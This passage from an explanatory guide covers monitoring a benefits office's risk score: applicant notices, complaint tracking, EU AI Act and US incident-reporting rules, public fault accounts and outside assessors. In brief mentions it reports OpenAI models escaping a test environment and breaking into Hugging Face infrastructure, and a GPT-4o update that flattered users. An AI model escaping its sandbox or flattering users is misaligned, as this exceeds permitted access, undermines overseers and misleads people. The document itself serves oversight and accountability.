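| The updated model reduces false positives by 25 per cent. | We expect to investigate about 90 people a month who have made no error. Until now it was 120. |
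| A data anomaly affected some outputs. | From 3 to 16 March the score used old addresses. This is why we investigated you. You did nothing wrong. |

A complete notice for a flagged applicant could then be quite short:

> We are checking your application before we decide on it. We chose it partly because of a computer score. This does not mean that you have done anything wrong. Of every 100 people investigated because of the score, about 60 have made no error. The main reason for your score is that the address on your form is different from the one in the city register. Your earlier benefit claim also counted towards it. If the address in the register is out of date, you can call us and we will correct it with you. A member of staff will read your file and make the decision. If you disagree with the decision, you can ask for a different person to look at your case. You do not need a lawyer,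 and it costs nothing.

The letter also needs a phone number, a deadline and the name of an independent advice service. If the score gets worse, the office has to change the 60 in the letter, so the monitoring plan should name someone to do this.

Translation errors can undo this work. The English version of Amsterdam's register entry, which carries a warning that it was translated automatically, calls applications for social assistance "life support applications" and suspicious ones "research-worthy". A newcomer who relied on it might think the entry was about medical research. The office should have a speaker of each language translate the letter and a second person translate it back without seeing the original. Differences between the original and the back-translation show where the meaning has changed.

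Next, the office should test the letter on people who have recently applied, including some who read with difficulty. Asking whether the letter was clear is nearly useless, since people may say yes out of politeness or because they don't know what they missed. It is better to have them put it in their own words and then answer a few questions:

- Does this letter mean that the office thinks you did something wrong?
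- Out of 100 people who get it, how many have made no error?
- Who decides what happens next?
- What would you do if you disagreed, and by when?

If one reader in five misunderstands a sentence, there is an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that at least one of ten interviews will reveal the problem. More interviews are needed to estimate the share of readers who understand the sentence. Even if 17 of 20 readers answer a question about it correctly, the true share could be from about 64 to 95 per cent. The office should revise any sentence that several people misunderstand and test the new version on different people. The word "error" is likely to cause problems, because some readers may think it means a mistake by the computer.

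### Unread notices, shifted burdens and fraud

Many people don't read notices. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) had 543 students join an invented social network. Of these, 74 per cent skipped the privacy policy, and 98 per cent missed a clause in the terms of service that demanded their first-born child as payment. This is strong evidence against long texts that people must accept before they can do something else, but weaker evidence against a half-page notice that arrives when someone's payment is at stake. A notice can also help people who never read it, because a welfare adviser who has read it can help dozens of clients. But the office should never count a notice as a safeguard in its risk assessment unless it has checked that people use it.

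A more serious objection is that warnings shift work onto the people with the least time for it. If each of the 120 people investigated needlessly spends three hours finding documents, that is 360 hours of unpaid work a month, and telling them that the score is often wrong doesn't reduce it. The office should do what it can itself before writing to anyone, such as comparing addresses with the registry, and correct known mistakes without waiting for complaints. It could also pay any undisputed part of the benefit during the investigation. The objection holds for an office that publishes its error rate and changes nothing else, but withholding the notice wouldn't save anyone those three hours and would make the delay harder to challenge.

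Investigators often fear that disclosure will help fraudsters. If applicants know that an address mismatch adds points, some will make their addresses match. Most will do so by correcting an outdated entry, which is what the office wants, but a few may register a false address. The office can limit this risk by keeping the exact points and cut-off secret and giving the main reasons only to the person concerned. It can still publish the kinds of data the score uses, as Amsterdam did.

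The office can also find out whether disclosure has done damage. Its monthly random checks of 50 unflagged applications don't depend on the score, so nobody can avoid them by learning how it works. If more people were evading the score, these checks would find more errors, although the office would need almost four months to notice a doubling. A sensible policy is to disclose how the score works and track the errors these checks find. If they increase, the office can change the score or check more files at random. The GDPR lets national laws restrict people's access to information for important public interests, but only where the restriction is necessary and proportionate. A general worry about fraud would hardly meet that test.

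### Complaints and appeals as monitoring data

A complaint can reveal a fault sooner than the official figures, because investigators may need six weeks to close a file, while an applicant whose letter mentions an address she left two years ago may call the next day. Suppose an office normally gets one complaint a fortnight about old addresses and then gets seven. Someone who sees all seven would check the registry import that afternoon, but nobody will notice the pattern if seven clerks each handle one.

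The office should therefore record every complaint with the case number, the version of the score, the main reason for the flag, the applicant's argument and the result. Three complaints with the same argument in a week could be a trigger in the monitoring plan. When the office accepts a complaint, it should look for other applicants with the same problem, since the 31 people with outdated addresses won't all call.

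Successful appeals also change the labels. Suppose investigators record 80 errors in a month's 200 flagged applications, and applicants later win appeals in 10 of those 80 cases. Precision then falls from 40 per cent to 35 per cent (70 ÷ 200). If nobody updates the closing codes, the monthly figure will be too high, and the provider may retrain the score on ten findings that the office has withdrawn. The baseline also has to account for successful appeals, or every later month will look worse by comparison.

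The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a draft from November 2024, would have required this kind of record-keeping. Departments would have had to document complaints, unexpected impacts and staff overrides, and use these records to find and correct problems. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, partly to improve testing and monitoring, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The Council of Europe also wants independent institutions to monitor the number and type of challenges to each system, and authorities to publish how they responded.

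The number of complaints is a poor measure of the number of mistakes, because several things must happen before a mistake leads to a complaint. Suppose 60 per cent of the people investigated needlessly realise that a score was involved, half of these believe they can object, and a third of those do:

120 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.33 ≈ 12 complaints a month

If the figure rises to 24, the score may be making twice as many mistakes, or a clearer letter may have led everyone who realised that a score was involved to believe they could object. Judging staff by the number of complaints would give the office a reason to keep the letter obscure. The office should record when it changes the letter, and compare complaints with precision and the random checks before deciding what caused a rise.

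American health insurance shows that the number of complaints can be far lower than the number of mistakes. According to the health policy organisation KFF, private insurers in the Medicare Advantage programme for older and disabled people refused about 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed against only 11.7 per cent of the refusals, but insurers wholly or partly reversed 81.7 per cent of those they reconsidered. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the refusals that nobody appealed against may have been sounder on average. Even if only one in ten of those was wrong, more than 280,000 mistakes would have gone unchallenged.

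Some groups may also be less likely than others to complain about mistakes. Over a year, the benefits office wrongly flags about 216 lone parents and 1,224 other applicants. If 12 of the lone parents and 132 of the others complain, lone parents account for 15 per cent of the wrong flags but only 8 per cent of the complaints. They may have less time, or fear that a complaint will delay their money further. If the office fixed problems in order of the number of complaints, it would fix lone parents' problems last.

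To hear from people who don't complain, the office could call 50 of them each quarter, chosen at random from those it investigated without finding an error. It would ask whether they understood the letter, whether they knew they could object, and what harm or expense the investigation caused them. The caller shouldn't work for the investigation team and should be able to reopen a case during the call.

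## Reporting incidents and results to authorities and the public

When the benefits office finds a fault in its score, it can write to the applicants harmed by the fault. But if other offices use the same score, the fault will keep harming their applicants until someone tells the provider, the other offices or an authority with power over all of them.

### What counts as a serious incident in the EU

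The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- the death of a person or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
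- serious harm to property or the environment.

According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), malfunctions include significant drops in accuracy and performance below the level the provider documented. A fall in the score's precision from 40 to 30 per cent could therefore be a malfunction, but it is a serious incident only if one of the four harms follows. The harm can result from a person's decision. In one of the Commission's examples, a lender refuses a loan after a credit score wrongly marks the applicant as unreliable.

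At a benefits office, a breach of fundamental rights is the most likely of the four kinds of incident. The Act doesn't say that such a breach has to be serious, but the Commission interprets it as requiring this, so that authorities don't receive reports that need no action. Under the draft, providers need to report only breaches that significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale, such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender.

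The draft gives no number for "large scale". Suppose the score wrongly flags 38 of the 300 lone parents who apply each month, up from 18. Most lone parents are women, so this may be unlawful indirect discrimination, but an official could reasonably think that 20 extra people a month are too few to count as large scale. If twelve offices use the score and all have the same problem, it harms 240 extra people a month. Only the provider can add up these figures, so an office that is unsure should send its own to the provider.

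Under the Act's amended timetable, as copied in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the duty to report incidents has applied since 2 August 2026, as has the right to an explanation, but a benefits score probably can't count as high-risk until 2 December 2027. Preparations are also late. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reported in summer 2026 that the Commission had not yet published its final guidance, due in August 2025, and that only a few member states had named their official contact points.

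### Deadlines and the first report

Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The Act also sets outer limits, which run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident:

- 15 days for most serious incidents
- 10 days if someone has died
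- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a widespread infringement, which broadly means a breach that harms people's collective interests in several member states.

The draft guidance does not define when awareness begins. The European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has separate fields for the date of detection and the date the manufacturer realised the incident was reportable, which can be weeks apart.

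A provider that doesn't have all the facts in time may send an incomplete report and finish it later. For a first report, the form has fields for the system's name and version, the kind of harm, what went wrong, the likely cause, the steps taken so far, the planned investigations and the date of the next report. It also has a field for the "number of users affected". At the benefits office, the users are 20 investigators, but the people harmed are applicants, who don't use the score. The office should make sure the provider states in the description how many applicants were affected.

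Reporting early carries less risk than a provider might fear. The reporting form includes a statement that submitting it is not a conclusion that the system failed or caused harm, and the provider can later close the case as not reportable.

### A timeline for the benefits office

Suppose it is 2028 and the Act's duties cover the score. The table assumes that once the office has confirmed the fault, it counts the fault as a serious incident.

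| Day | What happens | Who must hear about it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Investigators have found only 60 errors in 200 flagged files, and the trigger fires | Berg, the head of investigations, and Osei, the equality officer |
| 6 | Checks confirm the fall and show that wrong flags on lone parents have doubled; the office stops using the score | The provider first, then any importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority |
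| 7 | The 24 hours that the draft guidance allows for these messages end | Anyone on that list whom the office has not yet told |
| 8 | The provider has not answered a message sent on day 7 | The authority, because the office now takes over the provider's reporting duties |
| 15 | The 15 days end, if they began with the alarm | The authority, through the provider's report |
| 21 | The 15 days end, if they began with the confirmation | The authority, through the provider's report |
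| 28 | The authority's seven days for taking measures end, if the report arrived on day 21 | The Commission, which the authority must notify immediately of any serious incident |

A provider that first hears of the fault on day 7 might even put the deadline at day 22. The office can avoid this dispute by pressing for an incomplete report by day 15, which takes the provider little effort. If the same fault is a widespread infringement, the report is due on day 8. The office can't tell by itself whether it is, which is another reason to call the provider on day 6 instead of waiting until the office has written a full account.

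A quick repair can destroy evidence. During its investigation, the provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. According to the European Commission, such alterations include software updates, changed settings and overwritten training data. Going back to manual selection protects applicants without changing the score. The office should also save its logs and a list of the settings on day 0, before anyone starts looking for the cause.

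Other laws may add deadlines. For example, if the fault also leaked personal data, the GDPR normally gives the office 72 hours after becoming aware of the leak to tell the data protection authority.

### Frontier developers in California, New York and Illinois

American state laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful AI models, deal with much larger dangers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the copy of the statute at Counsel Stack. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public can also report incidents, according to the Legislature's summary of the bill.

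Critical safety incidents include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that such a risk involves a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve particular dangers, such as help with weapons of mass destruction. Even the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which about 26,000 families were wrongly accused, would fall outside this definition.

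New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers, a trade publication, reports in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that it covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. California gives developers 15 days after discovering an incident, so a company subject to both laws will probably prepare one report for New York's earlier deadline.

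A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An audit can uncover incidents that would otherwise go unreported because the developer overlooked them or decided not to classify them as incidents.

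The EU separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report incidents to the Commission's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by Bastians and Herbosch (2026), discusses a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch argue that it was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

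An initial disclosure may also leave many questions unanswered. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to check those declarations, for example by verifying test results.

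### Faults in medical devices

Medical device makers have had to report faults for decades. In the United States, a manufacturer generally has 30 days to tell the FDA that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Manufacturers must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody but would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out such near misses. In the EU, serious incidents with medical AI are mostly reported under the rules for medical devices, and the AI Act adds only a duty to report breaches of fundamental rights.

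These rules are better suited to a pump that stops working than to software that becomes wrong slightly more often. If a hospital sees 200 brain bleeds a year and its software goes from detecting 90 per cent of them to 85 per cent, the software misses 30 bleeds a year instead of 20. Each miss looks like one of the usual 20, so a doctor may see no malfunction to report.

The number of reports is also hard to interpret without the number of uses. If one product has 30 reports from 3 million scans and another has 10 from 100,000, the second has fewer reports but ten times the rate.

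The FDA has commissioned a system that could supply such missing figures. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, reports that ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, will build a national surveillance system for AI used in patient care. Participating hospitals will contribute data, and ECRI will analyse more than 12 months of results collected after the software went into use. It plans public dashboards and independent evaluation reports. More than 1,600 AI devices have FDA authorisation, and no central system tracks how they perform in hospitals.

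Hospital recruitment runs until March 2027, so the dashboards are probably more than a year away. Hospitals that join may also monitor their software more carefully than others do, which would make the results look better than the national picture. The contract pays for measurement but not enforcement, so the FDA still has to decide what to do when a product performs badly. Harvey, writing about the UK, the EU and the US in *Sharp focus* (2026), warns that monitoring after approval will help patients only if governments enforce and fund it properly.

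### What wide reporting achieves and costs

Combining reports can reveal a fault that no single organisation could detect. Suppose a software update lowers the score's precision from 40 to 37 per cent at all twelve offices. Each office finds about 74 errors in 200 files instead of 80, which is less than one standard error below normal. Together they find 888 instead of 960, which is three standard errors below normal and would rarely happen by chance. But no office has a serious incident, so the law wouldn't require them to report it. To catch the fault, they would have to share their ordinary monthly results as well as incidents.

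Rao and colleagues found that ways of sharing information about incidents are immature. Participants in their workshops asked how the industry could share incidents so that everyone improves, and some did not know where to report a model's bad behaviour as opposed to a security weakness. According to the literature they reviewed, there is no central body to receive reports, and the definition of "AI incident" is unclear. Several public databases exist, including the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor and MIT's AI Incident Tracker, but each uses its own criteria.

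One participant also complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Suppose 500 scoring systems and 20 chatbots develop serious faults in a year, and journalists report 1 per cent of the scoring system faults and half of the chatbot faults. A database built from the news would contain 5 scoring systems and 10 chatbots, so chatbots would seem the bigger problem. Such a database is useful for finding examples of what can go wrong, but not for estimating how often faults occur.

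Mandatory reports reduce this bias but create other problems. An incident report, like a chat log, can identify someone even without a name. Privacy promises to business customers can also prevent a provider from sharing what it knows. The law firm Latham & Watkins warns that a provider that doesn't report risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover. It also warns of possible civil claims, and a provider's report may help the claimant.

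Fear of blame also distorts the number of faults reported. An office that checks its scoring system every month may report four faults in a year, while an office that never checks will report none. If a newspaper ranks offices by the number of faults they report, the careful office comes last and has a reason to check less closely the next year. Authorities should therefore publish how much monitoring each organisation does alongside the number of faults it reports.

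In California, the public can't obtain incident reports through records requests, according to CalMatters (2025), and the copies sent to legislators and the governor may omit what companies call trade secrets. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will produce its own report on the incidents it receives. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, but it also prevents hospitals and benefits offices from learning from companies' incident reports.

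The right design for an incident reporting system depends on its purpose. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that existing proposals have conflicting designs and policy goals. A system meant to help engineers learn may need to keep reports confidential, while one meant to hold companies to account needs to make them public. It is sensible for an organisation like the benefits office both to send the authority a detailed report and to publish a shorter account without personal details.

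### Writing a public account

A useful public account covers what the organisation expected, what it measured, whom the system harmed, what has changed and what is still unknown. The fault described in the timeline began about two and a half months before the alarm, and the benefits office could write the following about it.

| Part | What the office could write |
|---|---|
| Expected | Before launch, we said that the score would wrongly flag about 6 of every 100 lone parents who apply, the same as for other applicants. |
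| Measured | From the start of March to the middle of May 2028, it wrongly flagged about 13 of every 100 lone parents. |
| People harmed | We needlessly investigated about 95 lone parents. At the rate we expected, it would have been about 45. Many of them got their money late. |
| Changes | We stopped using the score on 22 May, and staff now select files by hand. We are writing to everyone concerned and will refund bank charges. |
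| Still unknown | We do not know why the score got worse, or whether anyone gave up their claim because of it. Some files are still open, so these numbers may change. We will publish an update by 1 September. |

The first row is credible only if the office published the figure before launch. Finding the cause could take months, and the last row lets the office publish before then. The office should keep the first version online when it adds the update, so readers can see which numbers changed.

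An account should also include warnings that the organisation ignored. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update it withdrew is valuable partly because the company admitted releasing the update despite its testers' doubts. Other developers can learn more from that admission than from the fact that the model flattered its users.

The office should publish the same table every year, even if nothing has gone wrong. If it publishes only after a fault, readers can't tell whether a year without a table means that nothing went wrong or that nobody checked.

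### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

An organisation's public account of its own mistake is harder to trust when no one outside it has seen the evidence. In autumn 2026, two leading AI companies gave outsiders lasting access to their internal work.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a non-profit evaluator, had access much like an employee's. The company compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

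OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and the interpretability company Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay before publication. Having four assessors makes it less likely that one organisation's oversights will limit what the public learns, but an agreed scope may exclude the area where a problem arises.

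A company's right to redact can matter a great deal even where it has no veto. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. This reason may well be sound, but readers have to take METR's word for much of the argument. METR was still free to criticise the company, and wrote that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

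Bank examiners work for a public authority, and a bank can't send them away, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI let their assessors in voluntarily. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028 whether or not a company is willing, but an annual audit may miss something that a person in the building would notice within a week.

The benefits office could invite an outside assessor on a smaller scale, such as a university statistician who can read investigators' files under a duty of confidentiality. The agreement should let the statistician publish without the director's approval, limit redactions to personal data and the score's exact points, and cap any delay in publication at perhaps 30 days. If the office removes a passage, the published report should state its length and the reason for removing it.
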